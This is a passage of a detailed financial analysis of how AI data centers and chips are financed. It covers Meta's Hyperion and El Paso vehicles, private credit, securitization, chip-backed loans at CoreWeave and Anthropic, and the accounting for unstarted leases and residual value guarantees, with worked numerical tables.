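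Blue Owl's return depends largely on what the campus is worth in 2049, when the debt is paid off. If income exceeds debt payments by 15 percent, the owners share about $370 million a year from 2029, and Blue Owl's 80 percent is about $300 million. On an investment of $2.5 billion, that is a return of roughly 7 percent a year including the wait until 2029, hardly more than the bondholders get for taking much less risk. To earn more, Blue Owl needs the campus to still have value in 2049 or needs other income from the deal, such as management fees. A building with 20-year-old cooling and power equipment may not be worth much, although its grid connection could be valuable.

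### Hyperion's expansion and the deals that followed

In July 2026 Meta announced that it would expand Hyperion to more than 5 GW and invest more than $50 billion in the site, up from an original budget of just over $10 billion in 2024. *Meta boosts investment in Hyperion data center campus to $50B+* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the total including chips would be $250 billion. That is about $50 billion per gigawatt, compared with $41 billion in Van Nieuwerburgh's model.

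Blue Owl's role in the expansion was unclear. If Meta finances the expansion the same way, with 90 percent debt, the extra $23 billion would add about $21 billion to the borrowing that depends on Meta's rent and guarantees. Meta would also find it harder to leave. Few companies could take over a 2 GW data center in rural Louisiana, and fewer could take over a 5 GW one, so the sale price would probably be lower.

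Meta has used the model again at its data center in El Paso, Texas. BlackRock owns 80 percent of the project and led the debt sale, according to Stanciuc's *BlackRock raises $12bn for Meta's El Paso data centre* (2026). The site will have nearly 1 GW, according to Prior's *Meta Platforms (NASDAQ: META) Faces Higher Borrowing Costs* (2026), so the debt per gigawatt is similar to Hyperion's. Hindustan Times' *The Price to Finance the AI Data Center Boom Is Rising* (2026) reports that the $12.5 billion of debt has a higher interest rate than Hyperion's and links the increase to the flood of new debt from AI companies. Investors already knew the structure and had made money on the first bond, so novelty can't be the only reason these vehicles pay higher interest than their tenants would.

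A landlord can face hard financing terms even when Meta is the tenant. In September 2026 CleanSpark, which is developing a data center for Meta, had to offer investors large concessions to get financing, according to The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets*. CleanSpark has a low credit rating, and lenders usually depend on the developer until a building is finished. At Hyperion, Meta manages the construction and pays for most overruns and delays, so lenders can rely on Meta from the start.

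A company other than the tenant can also provide the guarantee. In Anthropic's October equipment lease, Broadcom protects the senior lenders, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. According to Epoch AI, the $24 billion of debt that Broadcom protects pays 5.75 percent interest, while another $4.5 billion that is unprotected and repaid later pays 8.5 percent.

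## Private credit, bank loans and debt secured on chips

Few developers have a tenant like Meta, which pays for most of Hyperion's overruns and delays before the campus opens. Most have to borrow twice. Banks or private credit funds first lend them the money to build, at a rate that reflects construction risk. Once a tenant has moved in, investors who want steady rent refinance that loan.

### From construction loan to bond

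According to *How Data Center ABS and CMBS Fit in a Broader Financing Ecosystem* (2026), by the securitization trade group SFA, the second loan can come from a bank, a private lender, the corporate bond market or a securitization. The developer chooses mainly by price and size, and depends on at least one of these sources being available when it needs the loan.

Suppose a developer builds a $100 million data center with $25 million of its own money and a $75 million construction loan. The building earns no rent yet, so the lender adds the interest to the debt. When the tenant moves in, the developer owes $80 million and the building starts to earn $7.5 million a year after costs. New lenders will go up to 70 percent of its value, which depends on the yearly return that buyers of such buildings want:

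| Return buyers want | Value of the building ($ million) | New loan ($ million) | After repaying the $80 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5% | 115 | 81 | $1 million left over |
| 8% | 94 | 66 | $14 million short |

The tenant pays the same rent in both cases. If buyers want 8 percent, the developer has to find another $14 million, or the construction lender must extend the loan or take the building.

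Advait Arun, of the Center for Public Enterprise, warned in 2025 that many of these refinancing dates could fall at the same time. By the summer of 2026 he was less worried, as he explains in PREA Quarterly's *Data center financing* (2026). In at least one planned deal, lenders had replaced the two loans with a single long one, and the hyperscaler had agreed to pay rent even if the power connection was late. This arrangement helps only developers that have a hyperscaler willing to make that promise.

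Without the promise, lenders can lose money before a building opens. In September Oracle sent the developer of its Jupiter campus in New Mexico a notice seeking to defer payments if the campus is not ready in 2028. *CoreWeave* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the $18 billion of loans tied to the campus were quoted at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar. Lenders would lose $1.8 billion if they sold all the loans at 90 cents. Oracle said that such notices do not by themselves show that a project is delayed.

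After construction, lenders can sell the debt through securitization. Bankers place a mortgage, or a claim on lease payments, in a separate company that sells bonds to investors. Bonds backed by commercial mortgages are called *commercial mortgage-backed securities* (CMBS), and those backed by other payments are called *asset-backed securities* (ABS). Coen (2026) reported in November, in *Blue Owl Preps $513M CMBS Data Center Deal*, that Blue Owl is using securitization to buy a newly built data center in northern Virginia that Amazon leases.

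Securitization traditionally protects investors by pooling many loans, so that a few defaults cost each investor only a little. Blue Owl's deal has one building and one tenant, Amazon. Its investors are lending against Amazon's lease, and no other loans protect them if Amazon leaves. Even ordinary commercial mortgage-backed securities have become less diversified. Attendees at an industry conference in January noted that the ten largest loans often make up more than half of a pool, according to the law firm Cadwalader (2026).

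The lease may also end well before the bonds mature, now that hyperscalers sign shorter leases. Some leases let the tenant leave early if the developer can't deliver enough power, according to Bisnow's *Data Center Transparency, Operating Concerns Raise Alarms In Ballooning CMBS Market*. A few landlords have negotiated guarantees like Hyperion's.

### Do lenders who sell their loans check them less?

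In the March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh warned that lenders who plan to sell data center loans "may lower underwriting discipline", meaning that they may check borrowers less carefully. A bank that sells a loan after six months has already earned its fee, and somebody else takes the loss if the borrower later defaults.

Van Nieuwerburgh cites evidence from *Datacenter Mortgages and Originate-to-Distribute*, by Gete and Mercader (2026). They linked mortgage records to details of each data center and its tenants' contracts, then compared banks that tend to sell, share out or securitize their loans with banks that tend to keep them. Data centers financed by the first group had more debt per square foot and more debt relative to their rent and value. The differences remained in matched samples and when Gete and Mercader excluded loans secured on more than one property.

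Gete and Mercader report in the June version of *Datacenter Mortgages and the Originate-to-Distribute Model* (2026) that banks more oriented toward selling their loans lent at leverage ratios roughly three to four times as high as other lenders did. These banks were also more likely to finance borrowers whose whole revenue depends on data centers.

A threefold difference probably can't refer to debt as a share of value, because if the cautious banks lent only 40 percent of a building's value, three times as much would be 120 percent. Debt per square foot can differ that much without the lending being riskier, because a building full of AI equipment needs far more power and cooling per square foot than an older one and so costs more to build. A difference in debt relative to rent is harder to explain this way, because a more expensive building should also earn more rent.

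Loan size could also explain part of the pattern. A bank may sell a loan because it is too big to keep, and the biggest loans may go to the most ambitious projects. Gete and Mercader describe their results as "consistent with" careless lending, but only defaults could properly test that, and they note that data centers have not yet been through a wave of them. Their work is good evidence that banks which sell their loans lend more against each building, but weaker evidence that these banks check the loans less carefully.

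US regulators have relaxed one of the safeguards. After the 2008 crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act made firms that securitize loans keep part of the risk, usually 5 percent. In August 2026, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission agreed in a letter that data center securitization falls outside the rule, according to *Data centre securitisation* (Stan, 2026). Lawyers say that sponsors can now hold less equity, although the letter has no legal force. On a $500 million deal, 5 percent would be $25 million. Even without the rule, an owner with $150 million of equity in the building has a strong reason to care about it, but an owner with $10 million may not.

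Almazora (2026), in *SEC exemption clears path for more data-center asset-backed bonds*, expects the letter to speed up these sales. Coen (2026) reports in *With Data Centers, Lenders Are Getting a Lot More Selective* that many lenders have nonetheless become choosier, and attributes the change to local opposition and to doubts about whether data centers deserve to be a separate class of investment. The economist Jason Furman (2026) argues in *Nervous Lenders Are Safe Lenders* that nervousness about AI debt is itself a reason to expect less trouble from it.

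### Whose money is it?

Banks lend mostly their depositors' money. Large banks have benefited from data center construction because few other lenders have both the expertise and the size, according to Mason (2026) of S&P Global. Insurers lend the premiums of people who will collect on a policy or annuity decades from now, so long loans suit them.

Private credit funds get their money mainly from pension plans and endowments. Some also comes from insurers owned by private equity firms and from individuals who buy shares in *business development companies*, funds that lend to businesses. Stefan Hepp, who teaches at Chicago Booth, traces the riskiest AI loans to these investors in an article for the school.

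The funds also borrow from banks, which blurs the line between the two kinds of lender. In Brookings' *The $10 trillion question*, the October podcast, Van Nieuwerburgh said that banks finance about 90 percent of their assets with debt and private credit funds about 50 percent, according to 许超. At those ratios, an $80 million loan from a private credit fund to a data center breaks down like this:

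| Who supplies the $80 million | Amount ($ million) |
|---|---|
| The fund's own investors | 40 |
| A bank's depositors and other creditors | 36 |
| The bank's shareholders | 4 |

A private credit fund makes the loan, but half the money comes through a bank. The fund's investors take the first losses, so the bank loses money only if the loan loses more than half its value.

Private credit funds borrow to raise their investors' returns. If a fund lends at 7 percent and borrows half the money at 5.5 percent, its investors earn 8.5 percent. If competition then pushes the lending rate down to 6.5 percent, the fund has to borrow two-thirds of the money to pay them the same 8.5 percent. According to Cadwalader's conference notes, private credit funds were borrowing more against their loans to keep up returns as their margins shrank.

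Many private credit panelists at that conference were avoiding data centers altogether because the deals were so big. Five months later, funds managed by Apollo led a $34.5 billion loan for Anthropic's chips. Both can be true if only a handful of giant firms can lend on this scale. In that case, the growth of private credit's role in AI that Aldasoro and colleagues described in January may be limited to a few lenders.

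### Loans secured on chips

In a chip-backed loan, the borrower pledges its GPUs as collateral, and the lender can take and sell them if the borrower stops paying. The sale repays the lender in full only if the chips are still worth at least as much as the remaining debt.

Suppose a company buys $100 million of chips with a $90 million loan and repays the same amount of principal every year. The table compares a five-year loan and a ten-year loan with the value of the chips, if they lose either 25 or 40 percent of their remaining value each year. All figures are in millions of dollars:

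| End of year | Owed on five-year loan | Owed on ten-year loan | Chips losing 25% a year | Chips losing 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 81 | 75 | 60 |
| 2 | 54 | 72 | 56 | 36 |
| 3 | 36 | 63 | 42 | 22 |
| 4 | 18 | 54 | 32 | 13 |
| 5 | 0 | 45 | 24 | 8 |

If the chips lose value at the slower rate, they always cover the five-year loan, but by only $2 million at the end of the second year. At the faster rate, a lender who had to sell them then would lose $18 million. The chips never cover the ten-year loan. After five years the borrower still owes $45 million on chips worth at most $24 million, and may need to borrow again to replace them.

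Nobody knows which column is more accurate. Hepp writes that faster chips displace GPUs every two or three years and that the value of a used GPU is still uncertain. But Oracle's four-year-old chips were renting for more than before in the autumn of 2026, though this was during a shortage.

Lenders have financed aircraft in a similar way for decades. In the March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh called the comparison imperfect because chips have a shorter economic life and their value depends on the design of AI models and on demand for computing. An airliner can fly for more than 20 years. A $100 million airliner that lost 6 percent of its value a year would be worth $73 million after five years, more than the $45 million still owed on the ten-year loan.

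Chips are also harder to resell than planes. When an airline fails, the lender can lease its planes to another airline on another continent. A rack of chips needs a building with enough power and the right cooling, and the likely buyers are in the same industry as the company that failed. Hepp points out that if several AI labs stopped paying at once, many used chips would reach the market together. Aircraft prices also fall in a slump, but owners can store planes until the market recovers without a better model making them obsolete two years later.

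Lenders can therefore rely on chips as collateral for only a few years. Beyond that, they depend on the customer who has agreed to pay for the computing.

### CoreWeave's two interest rates

CoreWeave buys GPUs, installs them in data centers that it mostly rents, and sells the computing power to companies such as Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It takes out separate loans against groups of these customers' contracts. According to Cape Fear Advisors' reading of the filings, one loan covers 90 percent of the equipment cost for one class of contract, reportedly Microsoft's, and 75 percent for another, reportedly OpenAI's. For every $1 billion of equipment, CoreWeave would have to find $100 million itself to serve Microsoft and $250 million to serve OpenAI.

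The customer's name affects the interest rate even more. On its third-quarter call in November 2026, CoreWeave described a new loan that would finance over 90 percent of the spending on a project, at a yield of 7 to 7.5 percent. Bloomberg reported the loan at about $4.5 billion, backed by chips and a contract with Meta. Cape Fear Advisors compare it with the two companies' ordinary debt:

| Debt | Yield, November 2026 |
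|---|---|
| Meta's five-year notes | 5.85% |
| CoreWeave's loan backed by chips and Meta's contract | 7–7.5% |
| CoreWeave's own notes due in 2031 | 17.9% |

CoreWeave's notes pay 9.75 percent on their face value, but investors would buy them only at about 74 cents on the dollar, which raises the yield to 17.9 percent. Annual interest on $4.5 billion is $326 million at 7.25 percent and would be about $806 million at 17.9 percent.

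Meta's credit explains only part of the difference in rates between the new loan and the notes. The loan has the chips as collateral, and its lenders get paid first out of Meta's payments, while noteholders have no collateral and get what is left. Earlier CoreWeave loans were also backed by chips and contracts, but PREA Quarterly puts the cost of much of that debt at 10 to 14 percent, with one part at 17 percent. Meta's contract is a likely reason for the new loan's lower rate, although lenders have also had time to get used to this kind of loan.

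Each time CoreWeave pledges its best contracts to new lenders, fewer assets remain to repay the noteholders and its other creditors. The parent company also guarantees most of these loans, so if a project fails, its lenders may claim a share of the assets that noteholders were relying on. This is partly why the loan is cheap and the notes are expensive.

The 7 percent rate understates the risk to the secured lenders, because Meta pays only for computing that CoreWeave delivers. Under the filed agreement, Meta can reclaim its prepayments if a delay lasts long enough. Several of the loans let lenders hold on to the project's cash if a breach entitles a customer to end its contract, but this helps only if the project has cash. CoreWeave says it is complying with its loan terms, and it has not disclosed any such case.

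CoreWeave's long customer contracts last four or five years, but its building leases run 12 to 15. The chip lenders may have been repaid by the time Meta's contract ends, but CoreWeave will still owe its landlords rent for another seven to eleven years and will need new customers to cover it. Customers are plentiful for now. CoreWeave charges more than $40 million per megawatt a year on short contracts, compared with $20–25 million on long ones, so two and a half years at the short-term price bring in as much as four or five at the long-term one. Short contracts earn more per year, but they give CoreWeave's lenders and landlords fewer years of certain income.

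### How AI labs borrow through others

Many AI labs rent computing power from a hyperscaler and so rely on its credit. A lab can also sign its own lease and have a supplier provide a *backstop*, which is a promise to cover part of the lenders' losses if the lab stops paying.

Anthropic used a backstop in June 2026 to get more than 1 GW of chips designed by Google and built by Broadcom. An SPV borrows the money, buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's rent repays the debt. This was a separate deal from October's $63 billion financing, and the $29 billion cap on Broadcom's support belongs to the June one. Epoch AI describes three layers of debt totaling $34.5 billion:

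| Layer | Amount ($ billion) | Interest rate | Protected by Broadcom? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 6 | 1 point above Treasury yields | Yes |
| A2 | 24 | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | 4.5 | 8.5% | No |

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. The money from a sale goes to the A1 and A2 lenders first, and Broadcom then covers what they are still missing, up to the cap. B lenders get only what remains after that. In the worst case Anthropic would default with the full $34.5 billion outstanding. The losses would then be as follows, in billions of dollars:

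| Racks sell for | B lenders lose | Broadcom pays | A1 and A2 lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 10 | 0 |
| 0 | 4.5 | 29 | 1 |

The B lenders take the first losses and Broadcom takes the next. The senior lenders lose money only if the racks sell for less than $1 billion or Broadcom fails to pay. The debt should never reach the full amount, because the lenders release the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, while Anthropic's rent pays off what was borrowed in earlier stages.

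The B lenders receive 2.75 percentage points more interest than the A2 lenders. If a default would cost them everything, the extra would cover a default risk of about 2.75 percent a year, or one in eight over the five-year lease. Lenders normally want to earn more than their expected losses, so they probably thought the risk was lower than that.

Epoch AI treats the same 2.75 points as the most that Broadcom's promise could be worth to investors, because A2 lenders also get paid first. On $24 billion, that is $660 million a year. The promise could be worth more to Anthropic, because lenders who lent $4.5 billion without protection might not have lent another $30 billion at any reasonable rate.

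Epoch AI and Hepp disagree about how much Broadcom's guarantee is worth. Epoch AI stresses that Broadcom has a longer record and more varied income than Anthropic. Hepp replies, in effect, that Broadcom's credit depends on building AI chips, so its guarantee is weakest when lenders would need it. Which of them is right depends on why Anthropic stops paying. If Anthropic loses customers to a rival, the rival may want the racks and Broadcom can afford any shortfall. But if demand for AI falls everywhere, Broadcom will lose sales at the same time as the racks lose their value.

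Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want the same platform to finance more than 20 GW by the end of 2028. At the June deal's cost per gigawatt, that would take almost $700 billion of debt. Broadcom could not back most of that debt as convincingly as it backed the first $30 billion.

Google provides similar support for the buildings. Five project companies have borrowed $15.2 billion to build data centers for Anthropic, which rents them through a cloud company called Fluidstack. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google covers part of the lenders' losses. The sites will have 1.43 GW of computers and need about 1.7 GW of power including cooling, so at Van Nieuwerburgh's prices the buildings and power connections would cost about $22 billion. Debt would be 68 percent of that, close to the 70 to 80 percent he considers typical.

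At Lake Mariner, one of the five sites, Google's backstop takes effect only when the lease begins. Until then, lenders rely on the developer, TeraWulf, to finish the work. This probably helps explain why the $3.2 billion of debt there pays 7.75 percent, two percentage points more than the A2 layer of the chip deal. Google also received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares in return for the backstop.

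Chip makers have also helped cloud companies borrow. In a $6.3 billion deal in September 2025, Nvidia agreed to buy any computing capacity that CoreWeave can't sell between then and early 2032. The agreement supports the value of Nvidia's chips as collateral, which helps CoreWeave borrow to buy more of them.

### How much debt is there, and who holds it?

On the podcast Van Nieuwerburgh gave a preliminary count of about $1.4 trillion of debt issued against structures of this kind, with banks holding $700–800 billion of it. Hepp's figures are much lower:

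| What Hepp counts | Amount ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' ordinary bonds | 520 |
| Project and data center finance | 250 |
| Private credit | 200 |
| Infrastructure and asset-backed securities | 60 |
| Specialist computing companies' loans secured on chips and other assets | 35 |
| Total | 1,065 |
| Total without hyperscalers' ordinary bonds | 545 |

The last row is the fairest comparison with Van Nieuwerburgh's $1.4 trillion because it excludes ordinary bonds, which do not involve a separate project company. His figure is more than two and a half times as large. Including the bonds would bring the totals much closer, but it would make the share he attributes to banks harder to believe, since Hepp finds that bond funds, insurers and pension funds hold most of those bonds.

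Part of the gap may come from loans that have been committed but not fully drawn. Hepp counts debt that borrowers have already drawn. Construction lenders commit the full amount at the start and pay it out over months or years, so a count of commitments would be higher. Counting loans to lenders could widen the gap further. If a bank lends $40 million to a fund that lends $80 million to a data center, adding both loans gives $120 million of debt for $80 million of construction.

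Neither explanation obviously accounts for Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate of $700–800 billion for the banks. Even if they held all $250 billion of project finance and had supplied half of private credit's $200 billion, their total would be $350 billion, half of his lower figure. The rest would have to be undrawn commitments or loans that Hepp leaves out. Until Van Nieuwerburgh publishes a breakdown, his estimate is better read as a rough upper estimate of the banks' involvement than as the amount they have already lent.

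Hepp's $200 billion figure for private credit is also uncertain, because he estimated it and could not observe the total. It is less than half of the $500 billion that private credit funds had lent to software companies by the end of 2025. Morgan Stanley cut its forecast for AI private credit from $800 billion to $700 billion in May 2026, but that forecast covers all the money lent through 2028, so it does not measure the same thing as Hepp's estimate.

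Hepp's $35 billion of chip-secured loans covers specialist computing companies such as CoreWeave. It is separate from Anthropic's June deal, which press reports also round to $35 billion. Anthropic's SPV is not a specialist computing company, so its debt must be in another row of the table or missing from it. If Hepp left it out, adding the full $34.5 billion would nearly double the amount of debt secured on chips.

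It is also hard to tell from the totals who would lose money first. According to Hepp, the riskiest layers are held mostly by private credit funds and specialized AI lenders, while banks tend to hold loans that are repaid earlier. Banks could therefore hold half of the debt, as Van Nieuwerburgh estimates, and still bear much less than half of the losses.

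## What company accounts show and leave out

Another way to measure AI debt is to start with the tenants, whose promises to pay rent support much of it. A balance sheet lists what a company owes on a given date, and most of the hyperscalers' promises about future data centers are not on theirs yet. Many appear in the notes to the accounts, where a reader has to know what to look for.

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private organization, writes the US accounting rules, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces them for public companies. Four of FASB's tests matter here:

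| Obligation | When it enters the balance sheet | What the notes should show before then |
|---|---|---|
| Signed lease | The landlord makes the building available | Significant leases that have not started |
| Renewal of a lease | The tenant is "reasonably certain" to renew | The terms of the option |
| Tenant's guarantee of the building's value | The tenant will "probably" owe money | The terms of the guarantee |
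| Debt of a part-owned project company | The company has power over the project and a significant share of its gains or losses | The most the company could lose |

The first three tests come from FASB's lease standard, ASC 842, which put most leases on balance sheets for the first time in 2019. A tenant still records nothing until the landlord hands over the property, however firm the tenant's commitment. *Leases Not Yet Commenced* (Sean 2026) gives the example of a lease signed in 2026 for a hall that opens in 2029, which stays off the balance sheet for three years. Meta has already committed to the rent on its first lease at Hyperion, which is off the balance sheet only because it also starts in 2029.

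The third test covers a tenant's guarantee of its own building. A company that guarantees another firm's debt generally has to record the fair value of its promise from the start, even if it will probably never pay. A tenant does not have to do this for its own building, so the same promise can look smaller in its accounts.

### Why isn't Hyperion's debt on Meta's balance sheet?

Owning only 20 percent of Hyperion is probably not enough to keep the project's debt out of Meta's accounts, though that is the usual explanation. It would be enough for an ordinary company, where the majority owner includes the debt in its accounts. But a project company with as little equity as Hyperion's normally falls under a different rule, for what accountants call variable interest entities. Under that rule, an owner with 5 percent may have to include all the debt, and an owner with 80 percent may not have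 to include any of it.

Under the rule, a company must include the debt if it meets two conditions. It must have the power to direct the activities that matter most to the project's results, and it must stand to gain or lose an amount that could be significant. Meta's guarantee alone probably meets the second condition, so to leave out the debt, Meta has to argue that somebody else has the power to direct those activities.

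This is a matter of judgment. Meta manages the construction, will be the only tenant and decides every four years whether to stay. But the owners may control the financing and any sale of the site, which would matter most if Meta left. EY, the company's auditor, accepted Meta's conclusion.

Whether Meta has to include the project in its accounts matters more than any of the lease tests. If it had to, the full $27 billion of debt would go onto its balance sheet at once, even if Meta was unlikely to renew the lease.

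### The probability vacuum

The lease tests create a different problem. From 2033 Meta can either renew its leases or leave and face its guarantee. In the March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh wrote that "one of these two liabilities is certain to materialize", although neither is on Meta's balance sheet. In the October podcast he called this a "probability vacuum" and said that neither obligation meets a 70 percent threshold.

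FASB's standards don't set a percentage for "probable", which means "likely to occur", or for "reasonably certain". Accountants commonly read "probable" as 70 to 80 percent and "reasonably certain" as at least 75 percent. Van Nieuwerburgh's 70 percent is therefore a reasonable rule of thumb, but companies have some room to choose their own threshold.

Taking 70 percent for both tests, his argument works like this:

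| Chance that Meta renews | Chance that Meta leaves | What Meta records |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | Rent for the renewal |
| 50% | 50% | Nothing |
| 20% | 80% | A payment under the guarantee |

With a threshold of 70 percent, Meta records nothing when the chance of renewal is between 30 and 70 percent. A stricter threshold of 80 percent widens that range to between 20 and 80 percent. The range disappears only if the threshold is 50 percent, because either renewal or non-renewal always has at least an even chance.

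Meta owes nothing under the guarantee if it leaves and the campus sells for at least the guaranteed minimum. The argument that one of the two liabilities is certain to come due is therefore weak, because it assumes that Meta owes money whenever it leaves.

Suppose that Meta has a 50 percent chance of renewing in 2033, for about $11.5 billion of rent over four years. If it leaves, there is a 60 percent chance that the sale price falls short, by $8 billion:

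| Outcome | Probability | Meta pays ($ billion) | Probability × payment ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta renews | 50% | 11.5 | 5.8 |
| Meta leaves and the price falls short | 30% | 8.0 | 2.4 |
| Meta leaves and the price is high enough | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | 8.2 |

Meta's expected payment is $8.2 billion, none of which appears on its balance sheet, so Van Nieuwerburgh's main point still holds after the correction. The correction even widens the range of cases in which the guarantee goes unrecorded. With a 60 percent chance of a shortfall, the guarantee would not reach the 70 percent threshold even if Meta were certain to leave. But the unrecorded amount is smaller than it would be if Meta always had to pay when it left.

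The probability of a shortfall is also well above 60 percent if Meta leaves because demand for AI computing has collapsed, so Van Nieuwerburgh's wording is nearly right in the case that worries him.

A better objection is that renewal rent is not a debt. Meta would get four more years of computing space for the $11.5 billion, and it can decline to renew. Companies don't record next year's electricity bill as a liability either, even though they are sure to use electricity.

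Meta's guarantee weakens this objection because it can make refusing to renew expensive. Under the lease standard, a tenant judging whether renewal is reasonably certain must consider what it would owe under a residual value guarantee, how specialized the building is, and how much the tenant needs it. A large guarantee on a campus built for one tenant should therefore make it more likely that Meta must record the renewal. If Meta and EY apply the test strictly, the vacuum may be narrower than the arithmetic suggests.

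Van Nieuwerburgh also wrote in March that Meta's accounts will be corrected only when it renews the lease or the guarantee takes effect. The correction could come earlier, because Meta would have to record a liability as soon as a payment under the guarantee became probable, which might be a year or more before the lease ended. But a liability of several billion dollars could still appear in a single quarter because the estimated probability of payment rose from 65 to 75 percent.

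### How much is off the balance sheet?

Hyperion is a small part of the total. In the March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh cites a finding by the rating agency Moody's that hyperscalers had about $970 billion of lease commitments, $660 billion of it off their balance sheets.

That figure is already out of date. 卜 writes in *纳入6280亿美元表外承诺后，Meta股票“贵了”35%？* that after the second-quarter reports, Goldman Sachs counted $1.5 trillion of lease commitments, including $1.0 trillion for leases that had not started. Sean added up the latest filings in November and got $1.3 trillion of leases not yet started at the five hyperscalers. If Moody's counted the same companies, the amount off the balance sheet has almost doubled in less than a year.

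Most of this comes from timing, not the probability vacuum. The leases are signed, but landlords have not yet handed over the buildings. Rent for optional renewals would be extra.

*The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports on a broader count published by the Federal Reserve, which covers the five hyperscalers plus the chip companies Broadcom and Nvidia. The Fed found more than $1 trillion of leases not yet started and more than $2 trillion of residual value guarantees and *take-or-pay contracts*, under which a customer pays for an agreed quantity even if it doesn't use it. Morgan Stanley's accounting team had reached a similar total of $3.1 trillion in August.

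Meta's figures show what goes into these totals. 卜 takes them from its report for the second quarter of 2026:

| Meta at the end of June 2026 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Debt and leases on the balance sheet | 112 |
| Leases not yet started | 279 |
| Contracts it cannot cancel, for cloud computing, servers, construction and other goods | 349 |
| Cloud computing it may have to buy | up to 15 |
| Most it could lose on Hyperion | about 46 |
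| Most it could lose on El Paso | about 13 |

Meta had $5.60 of unstarted leases and firm contracts in the notes to its accounts for every dollar of debt and leases on its balance sheet. It signed another $68 billion of data center leases in July. Sean estimates 27.5 percent growth in its unstarted leases in one quarter, which would bring them to about $356 billion by the end of September.

The $46 billion for Hyperion is much more than the $27 billion the project borrowed, so it must include other risks, perhaps Meta's own stake or its promises to pay for construction overruns. The figure is also a worst case, in which the campus would be worth almost nothing, so adding it to ordinary debt would overstate what Meta is likely to pay.

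### Why $3 trillion is not $3 trillion of debt

The Fed warns that these commitments are "not directly comparable" with debt. One reason is that companies add up future lease payments in the notes without discounting them. A dollar of rent due in 2040 counts as much as a dollar due next year, whereas a balance sheet shows what future payments are worth today.

For long leases, the total in the notes is much larger than what the payments are worth today. A lease that starts in two years and costs $1 billion a year for 15 years appears in the notes as $15 billion. At an interest rate of 5.5 percent, the payments are worth about $9 billion today, or 60 percent of the total in the notes. If the same ratio applied to all $1.3 trillion of unstarted leases, they would be worth about $780 billion. Fed governor Michael Barr expects the debt on the balance sheets of the Fed's seven companies to exceed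 $800 billion by the end of 2026, so the leases would still be almost as large as that debt.

Take-or-pay contracts are even less like debt, because the company hasn't already borrowed and spent the money. A contract to buy servers next year is mostly a plan for future capex, and the company will have the servers once it has paid. The contract does make it harder for the company to cut spending if demand falls, which matters for the claim that hyperscalers can always slow down.

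Some of the contracts also offset each other. If Meta agrees to buy $10 billion of computing from Alphabet, and Alphabet signs $4 billion of leases to provide it, their combined commitments rise by $14 billion, even though Meta's payments should cover Alphabet's rent. The total is therefore a poor measure of what the group owes to outsiders, although it shows how much the companies depend on each other.

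Unstarted leases are the commitments most like debt, because landlords borrow against them and tenants will have to record them when they take over the property. But a tenant might be able to delay or cancel if the landlord fails to deliver. The best simple estimate of the hidden debt is therefore somewhat less than $800 billion for leases, plus a much less certain amount for guarantees.

### "It's all in the notes"

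The strongest defense of the companies is that they hide nothing. Van Nieuwerburgh agrees that Meta follows the rules and has committed no fraud. All five hyperscalers disclose their unstarted leases. Microsoft puts them below its table of lease payments, and Amazon has a line for them in its table of commitments. Anyone can read these reports for free, and rating agencies already count lease liabilities as debt. On this view, Myers West goes too far in *AI and the American Dream* by telling senators that the vehicles mask companies' true financial health.

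But even professionals struggle to use the notes. In October Laura Martin, an analyst at the investment bank Needham, took Meta's $628 billion of firm contracts and leases that had not yet started and added it to the company's *enterprise value*, the market value of a company's shares plus its net debt. This raised Meta's enterprise value by 35 percent, compared with only 3 percent for Alphabet.

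The comparison was wrong. As 卜 points out, Martin's table had zero for Alphabet's firm purchase contracts, although Alphabet had disclosed $707 billion of them. Amazon's $130 billion was missing too:

| | Increase in enterprise value, Martin | Increase with all firm contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 35% | 35% |
| Amazon | 9% | 14% |
| Alphabet | 3% | 21% |

With the missing contracts included, Alphabet looked more expensive than Meta relative to its expected revenue. Martin's basic point about Meta was still correct, but her ranking of the companies was wrong. A standard table in every company's report would have prevented this mistake.

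Rating agencies count only some of what company accounts leave out. They generally exclude purchase contracts from debt, which is reasonable if the company will get something useful in return. But S&P's treatment of Hyperion ignores both the later leases and the guarantee, as Meta's own accounts do.

The notes also describe only one side of each deal. Meta's report states the most that Meta could lose on Hyperion, but not which pension funds own the bonds or how much their managers have borrowed. Barr warned that this kind of opacity can make selloffs worse, because investors don't know where the risk is. The defense is therefore a good answer to the charge of concealment, but a much weaker one to the September draft's claim that these structures "obscure contingent obligations."

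### Changing the accounting

Van Nieuwerburgh would like FASB to reconsider when companies record such obligations and when they must include a project company's debt. He does not say in detail what the new rules should be. The earlier example gives an idea of the options, ignoring discounting:

| Rule | Recorded for Meta's 2033 decision ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Current US rule | 0 |
| Average expected payment under the guarantee | 2.4 |
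| Average expected cost of renewing or leaving | 8.2 |
| Full guaranteed minimum | 24.2 |

The second rule is close to IFRS 16, the lease standard that most other countries use. IFRS 16 requires a tenant to count what it expects to pay under a residual value guarantee, even if payment is not probable. The rule would close the gap for the guarantee without treating optional rent as debt. But Meta would have to estimate both the chance that it will leave and the future price of a very unusual building. Its managers would have a reason to be optimistic, and an auditor would find it hard to prove them wrong.

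The last rule needs no probabilities, but it would mean valuing the campus at zero. Requiring a tenant to record the cheaper of its two choices would not help either, because leaving costs the tenant nothing if the site sells well.

In *FASB chair plans for new standards, semiannual reporting*, Cohn (2026) reports that FASB's chair, Richard Jones, was planning new projects in July. These may not include new rules for leases or guarantees, and large changes are slow. FASB began work on the current lease standard in 2006 and published it in 2016, and it took effect for public companies in 2019. At that pace, a project begun in 2027 would take effect in 2040, after Meta's first two chances to leave Hyperion. A narrow change to the guarantee rule could be much quicker.

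### Better disclosure and a map of the risks

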